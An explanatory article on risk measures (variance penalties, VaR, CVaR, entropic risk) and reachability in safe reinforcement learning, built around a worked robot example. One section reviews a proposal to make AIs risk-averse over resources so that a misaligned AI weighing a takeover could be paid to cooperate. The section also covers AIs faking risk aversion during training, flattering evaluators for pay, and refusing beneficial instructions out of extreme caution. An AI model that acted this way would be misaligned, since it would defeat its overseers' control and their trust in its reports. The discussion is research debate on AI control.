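# Risk-averse objectives and stochastic reachability in safe reinforcement learning

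## The problem, the basic terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, as the environment moves to a new state. Over many repetitions it learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to control robots, play Atari games from raw pixels and build strong players of Go. The usual objective is to find the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, which is an average over possible outcomes.

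The average outcome can be good even when a small share of runs end very badly. This hardly matters in a video game, but it matters for a robot that falls off a ledge once in twenty trips. Two tools address the problem. A risk term in the learning objective penalises the spread of outcomes or their bad tail. Stochastic reachability analysis values each state by the probability of avoiding failure, or of reaching a goal safely, from that state.

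### A robot at a junction

A small example introduces most of the terms. A robot at a junction J has to reach a goal G, either along a ledge or by road. The ledge action moves it to a narrow point N, from which it either reaches G or falls and ends up in F. The road is slow but has no drop beside it. Each attempt at the road either reaches G or leaves the robot at J, where it can choose again. The run ends at G or F, and there is no penalty for taking longer.

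| From | Action | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ledge | N, with certainty | 0 |
| N | go on | G with probability 0.95 | +10 |
| N | go on | F with probability 0.05 | −50 |
| J | road | G with probability 0.2 | +6 |
| J | road | J again with probability 0.8 | 0 |

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step and a rule for where runs start. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a robot that has failed on the road nine times still has a 0.2 chance on the tenth attempt. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always the ledge", "always the road" and tossing a coin at J are all policies.

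The return is the total reward that the robot collects in one run. Most algorithms discount it, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the discount factor keeps the sum finite when a run could go on forever and puts more weight on early rewards. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. In this example, discounting favours the ledge because the road takes five attempts on average. With γ = 0.95, the ledge has an average return of 6.65 and the road only 5. The example uses γ = 1, since the robot receives a reward at most once per run and the return is therefore finite without discounting.

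A value function is a number for each state: in the standard case, the expected return from that state under a given policy. At N the value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, and under "always the ledge" J has the same value, since the step from J to N pays nothing. The road needs one more idea, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of its possible successors:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

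Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, calls the right-hand side the "reward-plus-next-value". Under "always the road", the equation is V(J) = 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × V(J), so V(J) = 6. An algorithm can also approach this value by putting a guess into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each repetition is a Bellman backup. From a first guess of 0, the first three backups give 1.2, 2.16 and 2.93, and the tenth gives 5.36.

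The values of two states fit in a table, but a robot with a camera has far more states than any table could hold. The algorithm therefore trains a function, called the critic, to approximate the values from experience. The critic is usually a neural network.

So the ledge averages 7 and the road averages 6. Mixing the two gives a lower average than the ledge alone. For example, a robot that tries the road once and then turns to the ledge averages 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.8. An agent that maximises the average therefore always takes the ledge, and it falls in one run out of twenty.

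### Average case, worst case, and in between

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, sort the literature on risk and control into three attitudes to uncertainty. (They work with costs, where lower is better; the robot's rewards run the other way.)

A risk-neutral agent ranks actions by their average reward. In the example, the fall contributes −2.5 to the ledge's average of 7, and the agent values the ledge the same as an action that always yields 7. It prefers the ledge as long as the probability of a fall is below one in fifteen, the point at which the ledge's average drops to 6. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) describes the same problem in a planner for a spacecraft that inspects satellites. A risk-neutral planner ranks an inspection that may fail with severe consequences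 level with one of equal average value that cannot fail.

Under the worst-case attitude, the robot compares routes only by their most harmful outcomes. The worst outcome is −50 for the ledge and 0 for the road, where bad luck could keep the robot at J forever. The robot therefore takes the road, and would do so even if the ledge gave way only once in a billion trips, because the comparison ignores probability. Wang and Chapman consider this attitude suitable when engineers can bound the disturbances with confidence, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. Aerospace engineers have had great success with it, but many learning problems lack such bounds.

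Risk aversion lies between these. A risk-averse designer looks at the whole distribution of outcomes and accepts a somewhat lower average in exchange for less harm, measured, for example, by a smaller variance or a better average over the worst runs. At the junction, taking the road lowers the average return by one point and removes a 5% chance of −50. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what a fall means to the robot's owner, which can't be settled by mathematics.

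Policies learned from samples do behave this way. Naskar, Vivek and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a toy grid world of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along the bottom edge. Each step carried a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 30. The row beside the cliff, like the ledge, was the shortest way to the goal, but it had a 2% chance of slipping at each step. The top row, like the road, was longer and never slippery. Ordinary Q-learning, a risk-neutral algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state, favoured the row by the cliff. Two risk-averse algorithms, with their risk parameter set high, favoured safer routes farther up. With the parameter close to zero, one of them behaved much like Q-learning. In Abdin's simulated inspection campaigns, risk-averse agents cut the variance of the return by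 about half and suffered a mission loss less often, but they too had a lower average return.

The usual way of making an agent safe has the same problem with averages. Many methods track a separate cost, such as the number of steps spent in a hazard, and require its average per run to stay under a limit. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is below a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times the limit.

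They then measured this tail for five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The worst tenth of runs had an average cost of between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in the comparison, the average over all runs was also over budget, so the problem was visible without looking at the tail. The average hid the tail only in the ninth, where CPO (constrained policy optimisation) had an average cost of 19 against the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also earned little reward, 2.9 against more than 25 for the best of the others.

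### Two questions about safety

"Is the robot safe?" can mean two things, and the tools for answering them differ.

A designer can ask how bad the distribution of returns is, or how likely the agent is to enter a failure set, the states it must never reach. To answer the first question, the designer applies a risk measure, which turns the whole distribution into a single number. Wang and Chapman illustrate the difference with a city's stormwater system. An operator may want to minimise the probability that next month's overflow exceeds some threshold, or to minimise the average overflow in the worst 1% of cases. The best policy for one aim may not be the best for the other.

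At the junction, the failure set contains only F. The ledge leads there with probability 0.05 and the road with probability 0. Suppose the designer had scored a fall at −5 instead of −50. The ledge's average return would rise to 9.25 and its worst return to −5, so every answer to the question about returns would change. The probability of falling would still be 0.05. This is a good reason to ask about probability directly. Judgments based on returns depend on the penalty for a disaster, which somebody chose, often to make training work.

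But the probability of failure ignores the +10 on the far side and the difference between a fall of one metre and a fall of thirty. A robot can also minimise it by never moving. Tetteh and Fleming report cost and reward together because a policy can lower its cost by ceasing to do its task. Reachability analysis partly solves this problem by adding a target set, the states the agent has to reach, which here is G. We then measure the probability of reaching G before F. From N it is 0.95. From J it depends on the policy, and is 0.95 by the ledge and 1 by the road for a robot with unlimited time.

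### Two meanings of "value instability"

Engineers who complain that an agent's values are unstable may be complaining about either of two problems, with different cures.

Outcome spread is the variation of the return from run to run under a fixed policy. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) centres its method on this variation. It treats the return as a random quantity with a distribution, and the ordinary value is the expectation of that distribution. On the ledge the return is +10 or −50, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of about 13. On the road the return is always 6. The spread comes from the ledge itself, so further training doesn't narrow it unless the policy changes.

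Estimate instability is noise, bias or divergence in the critic's estimates while it learns. It can occur even when outcomes don't vary, as on the road, where every completed run returns exactly 6 but the estimates during learning were 1.2, 2.16 and 2.93. Those estimates moved steadily towards 6, but a neural network's may not. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the "deadly triad", a combination of three techniques under which value estimates can grow without bound: function approximation (a network in place of a table), bootstrapping (learning one estimate from another, as a Bellman backup does) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from the experience of a different one).

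Milder problems are common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2018 finding about deep Q-networks, which are Q-learning with a neural network. In most training runs across 57 Atari games, the value estimates jumped by more than 10% and then recovered. Such a spike may damage the policy without showing up in the training loss, the error measure that engineers usually watch.

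A wide spread of outcomes makes estimates less stable, which is one reason people confuse the two. Suppose the robot tries the ledge 20 times and averages its returns. With probability 0.36 it sees no falls and estimates the ledge's value at 10. With probability 0.38 it sees one fall and gets 7, which is correct. With probability 0.26 it sees two or more falls and gets 4 or lower, which makes the road look better. If the robot then takes the road, it makes the safe choice only because its estimate is wrong. After 20,000 tries the estimate would be close to 7, so the robot would go back to the ledge and still fall one time in twenty. A more accurate critic can therefore make an agent that maximises average return choose the dangerous option more consistently.

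Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They score variation during training, both over time within a run and between runs, separately from variation between repeated runs of one trained policy. Their training scores measure the agent's performance, not the critic's estimates, so they reflect instability in those estimates only when it affects performance. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

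### The order of the decisions

A designer who wants to account for more than the average return must first choose a risk measure, because "less risky" has no meaning without a rule that turns a distribution into a number. The designer then decides whether to apply that rule once, to the return of the whole run, or at every step inside the Bellman backup. Either option puts new demands on the critic, so the next problem is keeping training stable. The question about failure starts with computing the probability of safety when the MDP is known, then moves to learning it from samples when the MDP is unknown, and then to measuring how severe a violation could be. The designer can decide how to combine safety and reward only after these steps. The options are a weighted sum, a limit on cost, or a rule that lets the agent pursue reward only where it can remain safe. Testing comes last, and it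 is already difficult at the junction, where more than a third of 20-run tests of the ledge would record no fall.

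## Choosing a measure of risk

A risk-averse agent picks the policy with the highest score under its risk measure. Below, X is the return, so higher is better. Much of the finance and control literature uses costs instead, so maxima become minima and the lower tail becomes the upper tail. The meaning of the level α also varies between authors. Here it is the fraction of runs considered, counting from the worst, so α = 1 covers every run. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it is a confidence level, and α = 0 covers every run.

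Each measure below scores a guaranteed return at its own value, so the road always scores 6. The ledge returns +10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, and the robot chooses it if it scores more than 6.

### Penalising spread

The simplest measure subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

E[X] − λ Var(X)

The ledge's variance is 0.95 × 3² + 0.05 × 57² = 171, so its score is 7 − 171λ. The robot switches to the road once λ exceeds 1/171, or about 0.0058.

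Variance grows with unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose someone offers the robot a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The ticket has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. With λ = 0.02 it scores 10 − 18 = −8, while declining it scores 0, so the robot turns down a ticket that could not have lost it anything. Wang and Chapman likewise consider a variance penalty unsuitable for flood levels because it penalizes unusually low water as much as unusually high water.

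A semideviation penalty counts only shortfalls below the mean (in costs, the matching quantity is the upper semideviation):

E[X] − λ (E[max(E[X] − X, 0)^p])^(1/p)

With p = 1 the penalty is the average shortfall below the mean, which on the ledge is 0.05 × 57 = 2.85. The average excess above the mean is also 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. These two averages are equal for any distribution, so p = 1 doesn't really distinguish bad surprises from good ones. With p = 2 the shortfall is 12.7 and the excess is only 2.9, and the robot takes the road once λ exceeds 0.078. With either exponent, the lottery ticket's score stays positive for every λ up to 1.

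Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, points out another weakness of variance, which is that squaring differences makes it sensitive to the numerical scale of the rewards. Luo replaces it with the Gini deviation, which uses absolute differences between returns. Both measure variability using the whole distribution of returns, while tail measures use only its bad end.

### Measuring the bad tail

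Value-at-risk (VaR) is the highest return that the agent can count on with probability 1 − α:

VaR_α(X) = the largest t such that P(X ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.1 the ledge's VaR is +10, since the robot gets at least +10 in 95% of runs. The fall has a probability of 5%, so it lies entirely within the worst 10% of outcomes, which VaR does not measure. The VaR would still be +10 if the penalty for falling were 50,000. An agent that maximises VaR therefore takes the ledge at any α of 0.05 or more.

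CVaR is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. On the ledge, the worst 10% of runs are the 5% that end in a fall and another 5% that return +10, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20. For any α of at least 0.05, the ledge's CVaR is 10 − 3/α. It equals 6 at α = 0.75, and the robot takes the road at any lower α. At α = 0.05 and below, the ledge's CVaR is −50, its worst-case return.

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of the returns that are no higher than VaR. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, warns that this fails for discrete outcomes, and the ledge is a good example. Its VaR at 10% is +10 and no return is higher than that, so the shortcut averages every run and gives 7, the risk-neutral value. The form due to Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids the mistake:

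CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

Here z is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below z from z itself. For the ledge at α = 0.1, z = 6 gives −22, z = 10 gives −20 and z = 20 gives −110. The maximum, −20, is the CVaR, and the threshold that gives it, z = 10, is the VaR. If outcomes are expressed as costs, the maximisation becomes a minimisation. The formula is useful in training because an algorithm can adjust z along with the policy, without knowing the tail in advance.

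### Exponential measures

Entropic risk puts each return through an exponential, averages the results, and takes a logarithm to get back to units of reward:

Ent_β(X) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], with β > 0

The exponential gives very low returns a weight out of proportion to their probability. As β approaches 0 the ledge's score approaches its mean of 7. It falls to 6 at β ≈ 0.0098 and to −20.5 at β = 0.1, and approaches −50 as β grows without limit. For small β the measure is close to E[X] − (β/2) Var(X). That approximation puts the switch to the road at β = 0.0117. The true switch comes earlier because the exponential penalises a distant −50 more heavily than the square does. (During training these exponentials can also grow too large for the computer to store.)

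Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces β with a tail level α and searches for the best β:

EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { Ent_β(X) + (ln α)/β }

For the ledge at α = 0.1, the best β is about 0.083, which gives an EVaR of −43. Petrik shows that, at any given level, VaR is at least as high as CVaR, which is at least as high as EVaR. Here the three are +10, −20 and −43. EVaR is so conservative that a robot using it takes the road at every α below 0.997.

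### The coherence axioms

A designer might expect any sensible score to obey a few rules. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four, which in terms of returns are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y whatever happens, X scores at least as high as Y.
- Translation: adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the score.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by k > 0 multiplies the score by k.
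- Superadditivity: X + Y scores at least as much as X and Y scored separately and added. Combining two risks never makes matters worse.

The lottery ticket shows that a variance penalty breaks monotonicity. The penalty also breaks positive homogeneity, since doubling every return quadruples the variance.

VaR is not superadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined return can be lower than the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two robots are on independent ledges, each with a return of +10 if it doesn't fall and −50 if it does, and let α be 0.08. Each robot has a 5% chance of falling, which is below α, so each has a VaR of +10. The chance of at least one fall is 9.75%, which is above α, so the VaR of the combined return is −40. An owner who checked each robot separately and added the results would expect +20. CVaR is superadditive here, since each robot has a CVaR of −27.5 and the pair has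 a CVaR of −41.9, which is above the sum of −55.

Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. With β = 0.005, the ledge scores 6.5 and the robot takes it. If the same rewards are counted in units one tenth the size, they become +100, −500 and +60. With β unchanged, the ledge then scores −34 and the road 60, so the robot switches to the road even though only the units have changed. Petrik calls the measure often impractical, partly for this reason. The measure also fails superadditivity when X and Y are the same gamble, because doubling the stakes more than doubles the penalty. It does satisfy a weaker property, concavity, which means that a blend of two returns never scores less than the same blend of their scores.

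| Measure | Ledge's score | Robot takes the road when | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − λ × variance | 7 − 171λ | λ > 0.0058 | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, superadditivity |
| Mean − λ × semideviation (p = 2) | 7 − 12.7λ | λ > 0.078 | none for λ up to 1 |
| VaR | +10 for α ≥ 0.05, otherwise −50 | α < 0.05 | superadditivity |
| CVaR | 10 − 3/α for α ≥ 0.05, otherwise −50 | α < 0.75 | none |
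| Entropic risk | falls from 7 to −50 as β grows | β > 0.0098 | positive homogeneity, superadditivity |
| EVaR | −43 at α = 0.1 | α < 0.997 | none |

The monotonicity axiom is hard to reject, because an agent that violates it could refuse free money. Positive homogeneity is more debatable, because many people accept a coin flip for ten dollars but refuse the same flip for their house.

### Risk aversion as distrust of the probabilities

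CVaR has a second definition that does not mention tails. Let P be the probabilities in the model, and let an adversary replace them with other probabilities Q, subject to one limit: no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the lowest average return that the adversary can bring about:

CVaR_α(X) = min over Q of E_Q[X], where Q(x) ≤ P(x)/α for every outcome x

At α = 0.1 the adversary can raise the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.5, and the average becomes 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20, as before. At α = 0.75 the probability rises to 1/15, which is the risk-neutral robot's break-even point. So a robot that maximises CVaR acts like a risk-neutral robot whose model multiplies the probability of a fall by 1/α, as long as the result stays below 1.

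Every coherent measure has such a form. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls the set of allowed distributions the "risk envelope" and treats this result as the link between risk-averse and robust decision-making, in which the designer prepares for errors in the model. For EVaR, the envelope contains every distribution whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from P (a standard measure of how far it is from P) is at most −ln α. At α = 0.1, this lets the adversary raise the probability of a fall to 0.89, which explains the score of −43. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that deciding how cautious an agent should be becomes a matter of deciding how far to distrust its model.

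The adversary can only reweight outcomes that already have some probability, so the protection doesn't extend to any others. If the robot's simulator never produces a rockfall, for example, no choice of α will prepare the robot for one.

### Setting α, β or λ

These parameters mean little to a robot's owner until someone translates them into decisions. One way to do this is to ask the owner for a case in which two routes seem equally good. An owner who finds the ledge and the road equally good has in effect chosen λ = 0.0058, α = 0.75 or β = 0.0098, depending on the measure.

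But settings that agree at one junction can disagree at the next. If a fall from a second ledge is ten times rarer, with probability 0.005, but gives a return of −590, the average return is still 7. With the same three settings, CVaR is again 6, but the variance-penalised score is −3.5 and the entropic score is −94. CVaR averages the losses in the tail, so a loss ten times rarer and about ten times larger counts the same. The variance penalty squares the losses, and entropic risk exponentiates them. The owner therefore has to decide whether a rare, ruinous loss should count for more than its contribution to the average, and choose the measure accordingly, before using a break-even case to set the parameter.

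The dual form gives another way to set α. If engineers estimated the chance of a fall from a few trials and think the true chance could be twice as high, α = 0.5 covers the error. The ledge then scores 4, so the robot takes the road. An α chosen this way is easier to defend in a safety review than one chosen because training went well with it.

A very small α is usually a mistake. Once α drops below the probability of the disaster, CVaR equals the worst case and no longer depends on how likely the disaster is. A small α also leaves little data for estimating CVaR, since at α = 0.01 only ten of a thousand runs fall in the tail.

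CVaR is easier to explain than entropic risk, but CVaR of the whole return is much harder to optimise because the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far. Wang and Chapman note that the α of CVaR directly represents a fraction of the worst cases, while the parameter of entropic risk is only loosely a weight on variance. In their simulated stormwater system, the entropic problem took 10 minutes on 30 processor cores and the CVaR problem took 136 hours, with code that they had not tuned for speed. This difference in computing time does not matter for a single choice like the one at the junction, and CVaR is the easiest of these measures to justify there.

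### Risk aversion over resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, uses the mathematics of entropic risk for a different purpose. It recommends that AI companies train AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

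The argument concerns an AI whose goals turn out to differ from its developers' and which might try to seize control. Developers could pay it to cooperate. If it values resources linearly and thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. Suppose instead that its utility from a wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), with a = 0.01

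Utility cannot exceed 1, however large w is, so a 50% chance of everything has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Suppose the AI sees a 51% chance that humans will honour a promise to pay x dollars. Cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 at about $394. For an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

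An agent that maximises this expected utility ranks gambles exactly as entropic risk does with β = a, applied to dollars. The scheme is cheap because entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity, which was a nuisance for the robot. Under CVaR at α = 0.75, by contrast, an even chance of W dollars or nothing is worth W/3, so the necessary payment grows with the prize. The translation axiom also means that the AI makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor, so it doesn't take more risk as it earns, and trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much it owns.

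Risk aversion over resources is different from risk aversion over the return of a task. The training algorithm uses the return as a score to update the agent, and the agent cannot keep or spend it. Training the robot on CVaR would teach it to avoid ledges but would imply nothing about how it values money. Likewise, an AI's risk aversion over money implies nothing about its attitude to risk in the return. Forethought compares the proposed AIs to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own money but take nearly risk-neutral positions with the fund's because of their bonuses. A suitable payment rule can make both attitudes fit one training run. If returns lie between 0 and 1, paying −(1/a) ln(1 − R) dollars for a return of R makes the AI's utility equal to R, so ordinary risk-neutral training on the return also rewards the desired risk aversion in dollars.

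The risk-aversion coefficient a can be too high or too low. With a = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With a = 0.000001, it is close to risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and buying its cooperation costs about $3.94 million. Forethought considers even that affordable for a very capable system, so developers have a wide range of workable values.

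The most serious doubt is whether training can produce the intended risk aversion. Trainers can offer an AI small gambles but not a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles has to carry over to that case. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It also cites early experiments in which language models' risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly from low to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) later reported that training models on a described character can instil risk aversion that extends beyond the training situations. Its models had 9 to 31 billion parameters, and it left open whether their preferences are coherent enough for anyone to pay them to cooperate.

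Larger models already lean slightly in this direction. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had a risk premium (the share of a gamble's expected value that they would give up for certainty) of about 5% at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million. By comparison, an AI with a = 0.01 would swap an even chance of $10 million for $70. Because the models' risk premium rose with the stakes, a test at one scale can't establish a model's attitude to risk at another.

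None of this evidence covers an AI that fakes risk aversion during training because it wants to rebel later. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such a plan, but concedes that this is speculative. It also concedes that payment fails once an AI is more confident that a rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid, so it hopes to buy help from weaker AIs before that point.

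In a LessWrong discussion, *risk averse ais*, one critic argued that a cautious AI might wait until a takeover is likely to succeed, and that a failed early attempt would alarm people more than an AI's paid confession. Thornley answered that AIs attempt takeovers only when they have a real chance of success, and that paid AIs could supply safety research as well as evidence. Alex Mallen also objected that an AI steering a company worth trillions has to take some risks to do any good. Thornley replied with the hedge fund comparison, saying that the caution applies only to the AI's own resources.

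Steven Byrnes raised a harder case, in which humans ask the AI how to make its more powerful successors safe and cannot check the answer. If they pay for plans they like, the AI earns more by pleasing them than by being right. Thornley proposed paying the AI for good conduct whether or not anyone adopts its plan, and adding a bonus years later if the advice proves sound. That removes the incentive to flatter, provided the AI trusts humans to survive and pay. A commenter on *risk averse ais* on the EA Forum made the more basic objection that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen preferences. Thornley claimed only that the approach has a high enough chance of success to be worth pursuing.

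A last difficulty is that the utility function is bounded above but not below. The disutility of losses grows exponentially, as it did on the second ledge. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to avoid red ones. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones. An AI with the same utility curve that cared about human welfare might refuse a beneficial instruction, or do something far worse, to rule out a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought's report therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. A LessWrong commenter added that an enemy could exploit this aversion by threatening the AI with a catastrophe. Thornley expects a risk-averse AI to handle threats well, since giving in may be riskier than refusing, but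 says the question needs more analysis.

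## Where to put the risk term in the learning objective

The designer can apply a risk measure to the distribution of the reward at each step, the return of the whole run, the value one step ahead, the errors that drive learning, or a separate safety cost. The same measure at the same risk level can give very different scores depending on which distribution it is applied to.

Suppose a robot takes two independent steps and loses 1 on each with probability 0.2. Its total loss is 0 with probability 0.64, 1 with probability 0.32 and 2 with probability 0.04, so the expected loss is 0.4. Static risk applies the risk measure once, to the total. If the measure is CVaR at α = 0.2, the static risk is the average loss over the worst 20% of runs. These are the 4% that lose 2 and another 16% that lose 1, so the average is 1.2. Nested risk applies CVaR at every step. The worst 20% of outcomes at each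 step are all losses of 1, so each step contributes 1 and the nested risk is 2, the largest possible loss.

The gap widens in longer runs. Over ten such steps, the expected loss is 2, the static CVaR is 3.8 and the nested CVaR is 10. A loss of 10 occurs about once in ten million runs.

### In the reward of each step

A bank reviews its trading positions daily, so it cares about the path to the final total as well as the total. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, penalise variation in the rewards of single steps:

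J = (1 − γ) E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

ν² = (1 − γ) E[(r₀ − J)² + γ(r₁ − J)² + γ²(r₂ − J)² + …]

maximise J − λν²

J is the average reward per step, with more weight on early steps. The term ν² is called the reward volatility, and the whole objective is called mean-volatility. In the paper's example, two deterministic strategies both return zero in total. The first alternates between small gains and losses, and the second between gains and losses ten times as large. The variance of the return is zero for both, so a mean-variance agent would switch from the first to the second for the slightest improvement in average return. A mean-volatility agent may not switch, because the second strategy has 100 times the reward volatility.

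Low volatility also limits the variance of the return:

Var(return) ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)²

Multiplying the return's deviation from its mean by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the per-step deviations rₜ − J. The square of this average is never more than the average of the squared deviations. The two are equal when the reward is constant within each run, and far apart when positive and negative deviations cancel. Limiting the variation in per-step rewards therefore limits the variance of the return, but a low-variance return can still come from widely varying rewards, just as a share price can swing widely and end the day where it began.

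Volatility is easy to optimise because it satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation. An algorithm can train on r − λ(r − J)² instead of r, as long as it updates J when the policy changes.

The weakness of ν² is that it measures every reward against one common average, so it counts a predictable pattern as risk. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank selling a large block of shares. The bank expects its biggest losses early, when it still holds most of the block, and a volatility penalty pushes it to even them out needlessly. The paper's version measures each reward against the average for that step.

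On the ledge, the first step always gives a reward of 0 and the second gives 7 on average. If both steps are measured against their common average of 3.5, the undiscounted volatility is 195.5, of which 24.5 comes only from the difference between the two steps' averages. Measuring each step against its own average gives 171, the variance of the return. The road has a volatility of 28.8, although every run returns 6, because it is uncertain which attempt will be rewarded. The robot therefore switches to the road at λ = 0.0070 instead of 0.0058. The new measure still bounds the variance of the return for runs of fixed length. The bound fails when the length is random, since steady rewards that stop at a random moment have no volatility but an uncertain total.

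A tail measure can go here too. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of one period's cost once a system has settled into steady operation. This suits a machine that runs indefinitely and so has no final total. For a fixed threshold v, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a per-period cost of v + max(C − v, 0)/α, where C is the original cost of the period. But the right v depends on the policy, so their algorithm adjusts the threshold, the values and the policy together. They prove convergence only to a locally best policy, and only if the algorithm comes close enough to one late in training. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the algorithm came closer to the best CVaR than a 2025 method by Rojas and Lee.

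The criterion does not measure whether failures are clustered, so a plant that fails on 18 scattered days a year scores the same as one that fails for 18 days in a row.

### On the whole return

Static risk applies the measure to the total:

maximise ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here ρ is any risk measure. The agent avoids runs with a bad total, regardless of how that total arises. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) names interpretability as the main appeal of static risk, and an owner can understand "the average of the worst tenth of deliveries". Static risk fits tasks with a clear end, where the total is what matters to the owner.

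The difficulty is that the best action can depend on what has already happened. Suppose the robot first crosses a yard where it loses its cargo with probability 0.2, for a penalty of 100, and then continues to the junction J whether or not it still has the cargo. The designer maximises the CVaR of the whole return at α = 0.25. The worst quarter of runs then consists of the 20% in which the cargo is lost, plus another 5% of all runs, which are the worst of those that kept the cargo.

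If the robot loses its cargo, the run falls in the tail whatever the robot does next. CVaR averages those runs, and the ledge has the higher average. If the robot keeps its cargo, only the worst outcomes fall in the tail, so the road is better. The best plan is to take the ledge after a loss and the road otherwise, which scores −73.2. Always taking the road scores −74, and always taking the ledge scores −82.

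Now suppose the robot has lost its cargo, reaches J and recalculates. The 25% CVaR of the remaining return is −2 for the ledge and 6 for the road, so the robot abandons its original plan and takes the road.

### Time consistency and the running total

This reversal is a failure of time consistency. Suppose two plans give the same immediate reward, and the first will score at least as well as the second at the next step, whatever happens in between. A time-consistent measure then also scores the first at least as well today. Static CVaR breaks this rule at the junction, because "always the road" scores at least as well on arrival at J in both cases but worse at the start. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal definition and cites a proof that, under a few standard conditions, only measures built up step by step can satisfy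 it.

An agent can optimise the CVaR of its return by including the running total of its rewards in the state. Rockafellar and Uryasev's form of CVaR uses a trial threshold z. With z fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below z. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem once the state includes b, the amount still needed to reach z. After each reward r, b becomes (b − r)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. An outer search then finds the best z.

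In the example the best threshold is 6. A robot that reaches J without its cargo has b = 106. It will fall short by 99 on average on the ledge and by 100 on the road, so it takes the ledge. A robot that arrives with its cargo has b = 6. It will fall short by 2.8 on average on the ledge and by nothing on the road, so it takes the road. Neither has any reason to change its plan at J, because "J with 106 to make up" and "J with 6 to make up" are now different states. Bäuerle and Ott proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (2011) that, in general, static CVaR reduces to an ordinary MDP with an extended state. The drawback is that b can take any value, so even a tiny MDP acquires a continuous state space.

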